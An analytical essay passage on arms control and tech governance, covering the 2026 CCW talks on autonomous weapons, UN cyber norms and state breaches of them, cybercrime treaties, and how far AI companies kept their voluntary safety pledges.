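The change of government had less effect on American policy towards a treaty than on whether the United States would support non-binding rules and discuss them with other countries. The Biden administration had already resisted binding rules, and in 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. The 2023 declaration was not a sign that either administration would sign a treaty.

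### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW holds a Review Conference every five years, and the seventh, in Geneva in November 2026, was the natural moment to open treaty talks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal by the end of that year. In September, the CCW's expert group agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, which *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) described as a first step towards treaty talks. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the parties negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

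All of the seven except Panama had co-sponsored the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in both 2024 and 2025. Co-sponsoring a resolution takes more effort than voting for it, and was a better predictor here of which states would lead. Belgium, one of the seven, belongs to NATO, whose members almost all stayed away from the nuclear ban talks. An American ally can apparently lead a campaign for rules on autonomous weapons more easily than it can reject the nuclear weapons that protect it.

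The conference began badly. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and the parties had to meet informally all week, as Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. The proposal had a clear majority behind it, but not a consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the parties weakened it, draft by draft:

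| Time | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", and a protocol or one or more "instruments", all still in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
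| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules, and plainly regards the result as a failure, but the sequence of events is still informative. By two in the morning, treaty supporters had given up the guarantee of a binding text, and Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. If so, no redrafting in Geneva could have kept "negotiate" in the text.

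The word "elaborate" matters less than the reactions to it suggest, since the committee that negotiated the UN cybercrime treaty also had a mandate to "elaborate" a text. Changes to the rest of the sentence weakened the CCW mandate more. The cybercrime committee had to produce a convention, whereas the CCW's expert group has to produce "an instrument". Its members will draft the text in 2027 and 2028 and only then decide whether to recommend a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, either of which any party can veto. The mandate also no longer commits them to prohibit or restrict anything.

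The United States opposed a treaty because it preferred voluntary norms to prohibitions, according to Jurist. Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The treaty's supporters replied that the drafters of existing law did not have automated targeting in mind. Both positions can be partly right, because an attack on civilians is illegal whoever or whatever selects the target, but the law does not specify how much control a commander must keep over a machine that selects targets.

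Ondřej Rosendorf's *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021) anticipated the 2026 line-up fairly well. It examines which states favour a ban, and treats their support as a response to a military innovation that governments see coming. In a conclusion quoted in posts listed by Altmetric, a service that tracks online discussion of research, Rosendorf warns that it will be "exceedingly difficult" to bring in Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States if campaigners insist on a prohibition. Three of those four opposed binding rules in 2026. The warning implies that campaigners should ask for less, and the conference was a rough test of that approach. The majority reduced its demands throughout the week, but won Russia's consent only after dropping both the prohibitions and the promise of a binding text.

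Officials and campaigners disagreed about the value of the outcome. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a significant step forward. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International told the Associated Press (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026) that it put off a decision for two more years. A diplomat at the talks took a middle view, saying that a protocol "remains a possibility" and that the mandate is short. This middle view seems about right, because the parties have a date and a drafting task, which is more than they had under the guiding principles, but every state can still block the result.

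A vote might not have settled the matter. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supportive or open states, more than the 86 that make up two thirds of the CCW's 128 parties, but some were only open to negotiations and might have voted no or abstained on a particular text. A treaty adopted by vote would also have excluded Russia, the United States and Israel, at least at first. Rauf told Deen that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to go outside the CCW if it remains blocked, as other governments did over cluster munitions. He thinks their decision will depend on how the next two years go.

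### When states have agreed in advance

A consensus rule does not always prevent a ban. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle.

Sweden and Switzerland had begun the campaign against blinding lasers in 1986. For years most governments ignored it because they thought the lasers were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross held expert meetings and compared the weapons to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Human Rights Watch lobbied in Washington. Early in 1995 manufacturers advertised two blinding lasers for sale, which made the threat harder to dismiss. Shortly before the next round of talks, the US Department of Defense changed its position and cancelled its own programme.

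The American change of mind was probably decisive, and it required a fairly small sacrifice. Armies saw little military value in a weapon that blinded soldiers, and they had many other uses for lasers, such as measuring distances and guiding bombs. The United States wanted the ban to exclude accidental injuries from these other systems. Under the protocol, the powers therefore gave up a weapon that few wanted but kept the technology behind it.

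An older case shows governments deciding which weapons limits to accept according to their own military position. In 1868 Russia invited other states to renounce bullets that exploded inside the body. The result, the St Petersburg Declaration, was a binding treaty despite its name. Russia may have wanted to stop rivals from adopting the bullets widely. Britain, which relied on technology to make up for its small army, secured a clause that limited the ban to wars between the parties. All 19 parties were European, so Britain could still use the bullets in its colonial wars.

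In 1899, states meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. They accepted the limit easily because balloons were inaccurate and better aircraft did not yet exist. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewal. Britain had refused to ratify the first ban but now supported an extension because it worried that air power would threaten its navy.

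Agreement in advance was therefore easiest when the leading powers expected little from a weapon, or when they could keep its most useful applications. The British reversal on balloons suggests that a state may also want to ban a weapon it considers very powerful if it expects rivals to gain more from it. But governments often cannot tell who is ahead. *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019) argues that states keep new technologies secret to stop them from spreading, and that this secrecy also hides how fast their rivals are moving. By the time the leader notices a fast follower, the technology usually already exists.

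Autonomous weapons meet few of these conditions. The United States, Russia and Israel expect a great deal from them, and the war in Ukraine has raised expectations further. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted by Deen, attributes most of the year's casualties there to drones. People still steer many of those drones, and activists told the Associated Press that weapons able to strike independently have appeared in only a few places so far. But a drone that a person steers today may need only a software update to choose its own targets, so it would be hard to write a rule that bans the weapon and allows the useful technology, as the laser protocol did. A consensus text may have the best chance if it is narrow, perhaps banning only systems that nobody can control or predict, which armies have little reason to want.

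### Did the declarations replace a treaty or prepare one?

Critics of non-binding texts suspect that governments endorse them to avoid binding rules. A state that wants to keep its weapons can endorse a declaration, point to it when campaigners demand action, and argue that the new norms need time to work. The American record up to 2024 fits this account well. The United States resisted binding rules, offered a code of conduct and then wrote a declaration that mostly described its own practice. The declaration also reserves endorsers' freedom in other forums, so they promised nothing about the CCW talks. At the 2026 conference the United States again presented voluntary norms as the alternative to a treaty.

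The United States and China both refused to endorse the A Coruña declaration, which is evidence against the view that states use declarations to deflect pressure for a treaty. The United States even voted against a resolution whose main practical effect was a three-day meeting. A government that thought non-binding texts relieved that pressure would have had no reason to vote against it. The American delegation explained that it feared the resolution would start the world down a path to a global regime, so it apparently believed that non-binding texts lead to binding ones.

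The CCW's own documents lend some support to that belief. The parties agreed on human responsibility in 2019, and by 2025 their expert group had a working draft that 42 states considered good enough to negotiate from. The group then agreed on a definition, which governments had failed to settle for a decade. Stop Killer Robots sees common ground on an approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A treaty conference outside the CCW could reuse most of this work. The documents cannot show how much the declarations contributed, however. Austria, Brazil and Mexico wanted binding rules anyway, and the drafting took place in the expert group, not at the summits or among the endorsers of the Political Declaration. Løvold adds that the United States and Russia had heavily weakened the group's September report, so agreement on some points may be weak.

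Early texts can also influence law long after they seem to have failed. In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules against bombing civilians from the air. No major power adopted them, and by the end of the Second World War all sides had bombed cities on a huge scale. Yet the League of Nations invoked the rules when it condemned air raids in Spain and China in the 1930s, and in 1963 a Tokyo court relied on them in judging the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The draft helped lead to binding rules on air attacks against targets on land, but states did not agree on those until 1977, 54 years later, and the draft protected very few people in the meantime.

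The CCW's work in 2027 and 2028 should help show whether declarations prepare the way for treaties or replace them. If they prepare the way, some governments that endorsed the Political Declaration but stayed out of the 42-state statement would move towards a binding protocol, and the protocol's articles would reuse wording from the declarations. If they replace treaties, those governments would settle for a non-binding framework and cite their earlier endorsements as a reason to do nothing more.

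## Cyber norms that every state accepts

Every member of the United Nations, including Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and the United States, accepts the same eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. Acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally common among states that go on to cooperate and states that don't. Predicting which states will cooperate requires looking at what they do.

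### How the norms became universal

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, wrote the norms and agreed on them by consensus in a UN group on information and communications technologies. The General Assembly welcomed their report on 23 December and called on all states to be guided by it. Working groups open to every UN member reaffirmed the norms by consensus in 2021 and again in July 2025.

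No government had to sign anything or consult its parliament. Under a consensus rule, a state accepts a text by not objecting to it, and objecting to norms this mild would have drawn more attention than accepting them. The experts argued in their report, quoted in *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak and Rupp, 2026), that norms "allow the international community to assess the activities and intentions of States". The norms do provide a standard for judging activities, but a state's acceptance of them is no evidence of its intentions.

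Although states had agreed on the norms, a later expert group failed in 2017 to agree on how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Cuba publicly rejected wording on the right of self-defence. A government may therefore accept a voluntary norm and still oppose a statement about law that already binds it.

### What states agreed to do

Several norms concern critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, though each state decides which of its own systems qualify. Under one, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. A government can therefore claim that its attack was lawful or the damage accidental. If it hides malware in a foreign power grid without switching anything off, it has arguably damaged nothing,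 even if the malware could cause a blackout later. Under another norm, states should protect their own critical infrastructure.

States should also answer appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and requests to stop such attacks when they come from their own territory. They should not "knowingly" let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. A government that does not investigate local hackers can therefore say that it did not know what they were doing. The European Union took a stricter view in 2024, declaring that a state must act once it knows or ought to have known of such activity, although it need not monitor everything in advance.

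The norms contain no deadlines or numerical targets, and no inspector checks whether states follow them. They therefore lack most of the features that might lead states to keep a non-binding promise.

### How the European Union carries out the norms

Pawlak and Rupp compared the EU's laws, policies and institutions with each norm and identified 55 supporting activities. They left out member states' national measures. The table gives the main EU measures and the number of activities the study lists under each norm.

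| What states should do | Main EU measures | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate on security and stability | Joint diplomatic responses to attacks, regular talks with partner countries | 7 |
| Consider all relevant information about an incident | Compulsory incident reports in 18 sectors, shared threat analysis | 7 |
| Not knowingly allow misuse of their territory | Laws against hacking, export controls on surveillance tools | 6 |
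| Cooperate against crime and terrorism | A cybercrime centre at Europol, removal of terrorist content within an hour of an alert | 5 |
| Respect human rights and privacy | The General Data Protection Regulation | 5 |
| Not damage critical infrastructure | A 2024 declaration on international law, twice-yearly meetings of military cyber commanders | 4 |
| Protect their own critical infrastructure | Security duties and supervision for operators, joint exercises | 6 |
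| Respond to requests for help | Rapid response teams, a reserve of private specialists | 5 |
| Keep supply chains secure | Security rules for hardware and software, certification schemes | 9 |
| Encourage the reporting of software vulnerabilities | A public database, national coordinators | 7 |
| Not harm other states' emergency response teams, or misuse their own | Legal mandates for the teams, a public list of national teams | 3 |

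The last column adds up to 64 because some activities support more than one norm. The two norms that most directly restrict a state's own operations, those on damaging infrastructure and on harming response teams, have the fewest activities. None of the seven activities listed for them shows that a European government held back from an attack. The EU can do little about this, because its members control their own armed forces and intelligence services. Restraint is also harder to document than a new law, because a government is unlikely to publish a list of the operations it decided against.

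The evidence on assistance is also limited, because it involves partners that the EU wants to help anyway. EU members have run joint response teams since 2018, and by July 2026 the EU had given Moldova and Ukraine access to its reserve of private specialists. The norm covers requests from any state, so a request from a rival would be a harder test.

The study also does not show that the norms caused these measures. Pawlak and Rupp judged each measure by how well it fits a norm, regardless of why it was adopted. The EU's rules on cybercrime go back to the early 1990s, and both the European cybercrime centre and the directive against attacks on information systems date from 2013, two years before the norms. The study calls it "alignment" when states help shape the norms and project their existing practice onto them, much as the United States did with its declaration on military AI.

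EU laws rarely mention the norms. Pawlak and Rupp suggest that the norms may have had little effect, or that officials may have absorbed them so thoroughly that they no longer cite them. The second explanation is hard to test because a lack of references to the norms would count as evidence for it. The documents that do cite the UN framework are mostly diplomatic, such as a 2022 policy on the EU's "cyber posture" and statements condemning attacks. The laws that impose duties on companies seem to have come from the EU's own concerns about security and its internal market.

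The EU also has an interest in showing that it follows the norms. It argues that states should carry out existing commitments before negotiating new ones, and Pawlak and Rupp openly recommend documenting implementation to answer Russia and others who disagree. They advise the EU to link its laws to the norms more explicitly in public. If it does, later observers will find it harder to tell which measures the norms influenced.

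Even so, the EU has left a fuller record than most governments. Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom have published papers linking domestic measures to specific norms, but no EU member has published a full account. Czechia is the only UN member to have published its answers to a UN research institute's survey on implementation. States failed to agree on a voluntary checklist in the final phase of the last working group. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted its own checklist in February 2025.

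### Breaches that governments have attributed to one another

On the day the General Assembly welcomed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and others, including NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017 and disabled computers at hospitals, banks and shipping companies around the world. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. Russia, whose expert had helped to write the norms, denied responsibility.

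Governments have also accused other states that accept the norms. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry, a program that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. In 2022 Albania broke off relations with Iran, which it blamed for a cyberattack on Albanian government systems. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for disabling a satellite network about an hour before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine's army and customers across Europe used the network. China has accused the United States of hacking, most recently in October 2025, when it said the target was the centre that keeps China's national time.

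Some accusations concern conduct that the norms may not cover. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies warned that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American energy, water and transport networks in order to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. Even if the accusation is correct, the infrastructure norm concerns damage and loss of service, and the hackers had not yet damaged anything.

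These cases show that states break norms they have accepted, but not how often they comply. Nobody knows how many operations stay secret, and governments choose which ones to publicise. The EU can accuse a state only if all its members agree. Under its guidelines, they should weigh the evidence, the risk of retaliation and the effect on intelligence work, and the EU does not consider itself legally obliged to publish the evidence. Allies seldom accuse one another, so a state that nobody has accused may have followed the norms or may be allied with the governments best able to trace an attack.

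### The US–China agreement on commercial theft

The eleven norms do not specifically ban the theft of trade secrets, so the United States sought a separate promise from China. On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The promise was not legally binding, and it left both countries free to spy for military and political purposes.

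The agreement is a rare chance to see whether a cyber promise changed conduct, because the security company FireEye recorded intrusions before and after it. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. FireEye found that these groups broke into 262 networks between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 belonged to American organisations and 80 to organisations in 25 other countries.

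The company counted 60 intrusions in February 2013, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the monthly count fell from above 70 in April 2014 to below five in May 2016, a drop of more than 90%.

The size of the fall is uncertain. FireEye saw only part of the activity because it relied on its own clients and monitoring systems. It counted every successful entry into a network, including those for political or military spying, which the agreement did not ban. Intruders can also go unnoticed for months, so victims had probably not yet discovered some of the intrusions from spring 2016 when FireEye published its report that June. These problems are unlikely to explain all of the fall.

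### Why the intrusions fell

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye described the agreement as "one point amongst dramatic changes" and attributed the decline to Xi's reforms, the exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure.

Public exposure alone does not explain the timing of the decline well. In February 2013 a report linked years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, but there were more intrusions 14 months later than when the report appeared. (FireEye claims the report as its own work, which gave it some reason to credit exposure.) The indictments fit the timing better. The decline began around May 2014, when the United States charged five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking, but this does not prove that the indictments caused the decline.

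Military reform is harder to date. Xi was already campaigning against corruption in 2013, which may have discouraged officers from using state resources for private hacking, and he took personal charge of internet security policy in February 2014. These early steps towards central control could have contributed to the decline, but the reorganisation that placed the army's cyber operations under a single new force came on 31 December 2015, after the agreement and too late to have started the decline.

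The threat of sanctions came after the indictments. Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyber attacks in April 2015, and by the end of August American newspapers were reporting that officials were preparing them against Chinese companies and individuals. Intrusions dropped again shortly before Xi's visit in September. FireEye suggested that China might have arranged the drop to avoid embarrassment during the summit.

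The agreement therefore cannot have started the decline. Expectation of the agreement is not a convincing explanation either, except for the last few weeks, because the two governments settled its terms hurriedly that September. The agreement may still have prevented a rebound or pushed the numbers lower than they would otherwise have been. Kevin Mandia of FireEye, quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, thought the various pressures had "all contributed to a positive result".

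Comparing countries would be a better test. If the agreement with Washington was the main cause, intrusions into American companies should have fallen faster after September 2015 than intrusions elsewhere. The gap might have lasted only a few weeks, since Britain obtained a similar promise in October and the G20 group of large economies, which includes China, adopted the rule in November. FireEye reported a combined decline for the United States and 25 other countries, without separate monthly totals, so its figures do not allow this comparison.

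### Changes in targets and later accusations

Some of the Chinese hacking seems to have shifted to other countries. Segal cites Kaspersky, a Russian security company, which found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. FireEye saw suspected Chinese groups send deceptive emails to targets in Taiwan, Vietnam, Japan and several other places. One group apparently stopped attacking American organisations but kept using hacked American servers to break into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan.

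FireEye found no coordinated shift in the groups' tactics. One group used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016, while another replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them. The lack of coordination is some evidence against a single order from Beijing, but the groups included contractors and criminals as well as soldiers, and the government may not have controlled them all.

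Thirteen groups were still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. It is hard to say how many of these intrusions broke the promise, because an outsider would need to know who received the stolen files to distinguish permitted spying from forbidden theft. At one American technology company, a group gathered data about navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses. At several others, FireEye saw no data leave the network.

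American observers were fairly positive at first. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that, according to security executives and government advisers, China "appears to be abiding" by its pledge, although a senior official told Reuters that the government had not finished its own assessment. In March 2018 a report by the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still hacking American companies for trade secrets. Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's chief cyber diplomat, told Inside Cybersecurity that the report did not make clear whether China had broken the agreement.

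The accusation became firmer in November 2018. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was violating the agreement and was "well beyond the bounds" of it, according to Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking deal* (2018). Joyce also said the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement. Both can be true, because fewer attacks may still include forbidden ones. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men, who they said worked with China's Ministry of State Security, with stealing data from companies in at least a dozen countries. Britain said the campaign broke China's promises to it and to the G20.

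The threat of sanctions probably led to both the promise and some of China's restraint around that time. The promise then gave the United States an agreed standard to cite when it complained. China's restraint seems to have lasted two or three years at most, and relations worsened sharply in 2018 as the two countries imposed tariffs on each other. A government that holds back because of a threat has less reason to continue once its rival imposes penalties anyway. No treaty on commercial cyber theft followed, even though the leading economies had all accepted the rule.

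### Two cybercrime treaties

Governments have concluded two global treaties on cybercrime, which oblige them to outlaw acts such as hacking and to help one another's police gather electronic evidence. These duties match the norm on crime and terrorism and partly match the one on misuse of territory. The treaties do not turn the norms on state restraint into law, since neither limits what a state's own military or intelligence hackers may do.

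The Council of Europe opened the older treaty, the Budapest Convention, for signature in 2001, so it cannot have resulted from norms agreed in 2015. Its parties include the United States and every EU member, but Russia and China never joined. Russia proposed a UN treaty instead, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin work on one.

| | Eleven norms | Budapest Convention | UN cybercrime convention | New binding rules on state conduct |
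|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU members | Accept | All are parties | About two thirds have signed | Oppose |
| United States | Accepts | Party | Has not signed | Opposes |
| Russia | Accepts | Not a party | Has signed | Favours |
| Iran | Accepts | Not a party | Has signed | Favours |
| Cuba | Accepts | Not a party | Has signed | Favours |

Only the first column is the same for every state. A government's position on one binding text is also a poor guide to its position on another. EU members oppose a treaty on state conduct, but they all belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and most have signed the UN cybercrime convention.

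Opposition to starting the UN negotiations did not reliably predict a refusal to sign either. EU members, Britain, Canada and Australia voted against the proposal in 2019, then joined the talks and helped narrow the text. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024, and Britain, Canada, Australia and most EU members have since signed it. The United States also voted no but has not signed, and told The Record in October 2025 that it was still reviewing the treaty. The committee could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, so opponents who wanted a better treaty could not rely on a veto and had a reason to take part.

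Joining has been slow. Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a Dutch government record, lists 76 signatories as of May 2026, including the EU. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) puts the total at 96 by 4 December. Only three parties had ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Signing closes on 31 December 2026, so some recent signatories may have signed to keep their options open.

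A state that ratifies a treaty may still avoid the parts it finds most inconvenient. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, the three states that have ratified the convention, have each exempted themselves from the clause that would send disputes to the International Court of Justice. Qatar has also rejected three articles on sexual offences, citing Islamic law and its national legislation and values. Russia plans to put the convention to its parliament by the end of 2026 and to ratify with reservations of its own, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

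### Why accused states call for a treaty

Russia, Iran and Cuba want new binding rules on state conduct in cyberspace, and in 2023 North Korea joined Russia in proposing a convention. Other governments have publicly accused three of these four states of serious cyberattacks. The accused states deny this, so they see no contradiction in seeking binding rules. A government might also break voluntary norms and still want a treaty, for several reasons.

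One explanation is that the treaty may mainly restrict individuals and companies rather than the governments that sign it. The latest proposals for the cybercrime convention support this. States are discussing a possible additional protocol before the convention has taken effect, and *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) compares the drafts. Russia's draft would cover extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content, and would extend electronic surveillance. China's would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. These rules would bind individuals and companies and give governments more power over them. The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand have asked for proof of a gap in existing law before states add new offences.

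A treaty on state conduct would be different, because it could restrict Russia's own operations. Western critics suspect that Russia expects to evade such a treaty because attacks are hard to trace, while governments with independent courts and a free press would have more trouble hiding a breach. Fear of American strength could also explain the proposal. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance and hacking, and a state that considers itself behind has reason to want limits on the leader, as Britain did over bombing from balloons.

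A government also risks little by proposing a treaty that others are certain to refuse. The proposal lets it appear to want strict rules while it argues about the next text instead of answering for its conduct under the last one. Russia, Iran and Cuba have complained that UN discussions "overemphasize" carrying out the existing norms. A proposal to give independent investigators access to a suspected attacker's networks would be much stronger evidence that a government wants strict rules.

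Advocacy for the cybercrime convention helped to predict who would join it. Russia proposed the convention, signed it on the first day and is preparing to ratify it. Advocacy did not predict restraint in cyber operations, which the convention does not regulate. China's accusations against the United States suggest that opposing a treaty does not prove good conduct either.

### The permanent UN forum

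In July 2025, after four years of work, the last working group agreed by consensus to create a permanent successor. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes it as the first of its kind on international cyber security. The General Assembly endorsed it as the Global Mechanism. The forum covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building between states, and help for states with less expertise. It will hold a plenary session every year and a review conference every five years, with the first review in 2030, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

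Its mandate is a compromise between the EU's position and Russia's. States are to discuss the voluntary norms and how to implement them, while "recognizing that additional norms could be developed over time". The mandate allows work on new norms but does not commit states to negotiating a treaty.

Delegates repeated old disagreements at the first meetings of the UN Global Mechanism. In March 2026 they elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair but could not agree on an agenda for the plenary sessions or on who would lead the working groups, as Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records. Iran and Russia wanted the agenda to follow the mandate more precisely. According to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the first full plenary in July, while the EU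 promoted practical cooperation.

The forum works by consensus, and Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, warned after the March session that progress would slow if states took consensus to mean unanimity. Russia would then need Western consent to open treaty talks there, and Western governments would need Russia's to adopt a checklist for the norms. Either side could take its proposal to the General Assembly instead, as Russia did with the cybercrime treaty. The forum's two working groups, one on substantive issues and one on building expertise, are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026.

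## Company pledges on frontier AI and the laws that followed

The leading AI companies have made three main sets of pledges on frontier AI: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. Nearly all of them made the first two, so whether a company made a pledge does little to predict whether it supported the laws that followed.

### The White House commitments of 2023

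In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies made them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model) from theft. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

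Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately made each of the 480 decisions and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

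The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%, although Apple had made the commitments only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
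| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The study gives two average scores for protecting model weights, 17% in its summary and 23% in its results. They differ because a detailed table gives Palantir full marks, while the text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero. Both averages are low, but one company's score changes the result by six points, so neither figure is strong evidence.

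The high score for labelling is also misleading. Half of the companies made no models that produce images or audio, and most of these received full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Every company also earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies would do anyway to sell them.

### Why a low score does not prove a breach

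Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A zero on an indicator for the other seven means the researchers found insufficient public evidence, either because the company did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did. A company may have good reason not to disclose, for example, how it monitors its staff for theft. If the companies kept 80% of their promises but published proof for only two thirds of those they kept, their average score would be 53%, the same average that Wang and colleagues found.

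Some scores may be too generous because the researchers gave a point for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Such scoring choices were hard to avoid because commitments like "protect children" set no clear threshold for how much a company must do.

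Companies that made the commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that joined in September. The two-month difference is unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better, which would be screening. The gap could also reflect constraint, if the first group felt more public pressure and did more to meet its pledge. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

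Timing itself seems to have mattered little. Inflection signed early, in July 2023, but scored 37%, below the average for the September group. The other six early signers had the six highest scores, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Membership is therefore more closely associated with high scores than the date of signing is. It may reflect a company's size and existing safety work, or the forum's technical guidance may have helped its members comply.

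Information sharing with the government is the best candidate for a change in conduct. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on this indicator, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute assess their models. The institute did not exist when they made the commitments, so the arrangement was new, but it is unknown whether they would have agreed to it without the pledge.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

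The Seoul pledge was more demanding. Sixteen companies agreed to it in May 2024, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed 20 by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would test frontier models for severe risks and what it would do if it found them. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, each company also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

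This pledge had a deadline and called for a public document, so outsiders could easily see which companies had kept that part of it. METR is a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025. The table combines that count with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the companies that had not published one.

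| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A narrower document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The total was still twelve in early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. None of the three Chinese companies on the list (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a framework. California has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026, so a new framework from one of these developers is now weaker evidence that it is keeping its Seoul promise.

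Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the summit opened, so the pledge cannot have caused those. The other nine came later, and several companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. That timing is fairly good evidence that the pledge constrained companies, because one that wanted a framework anyway had no reason to finish it that week. The deadline probably at least made some companies publish sooner.

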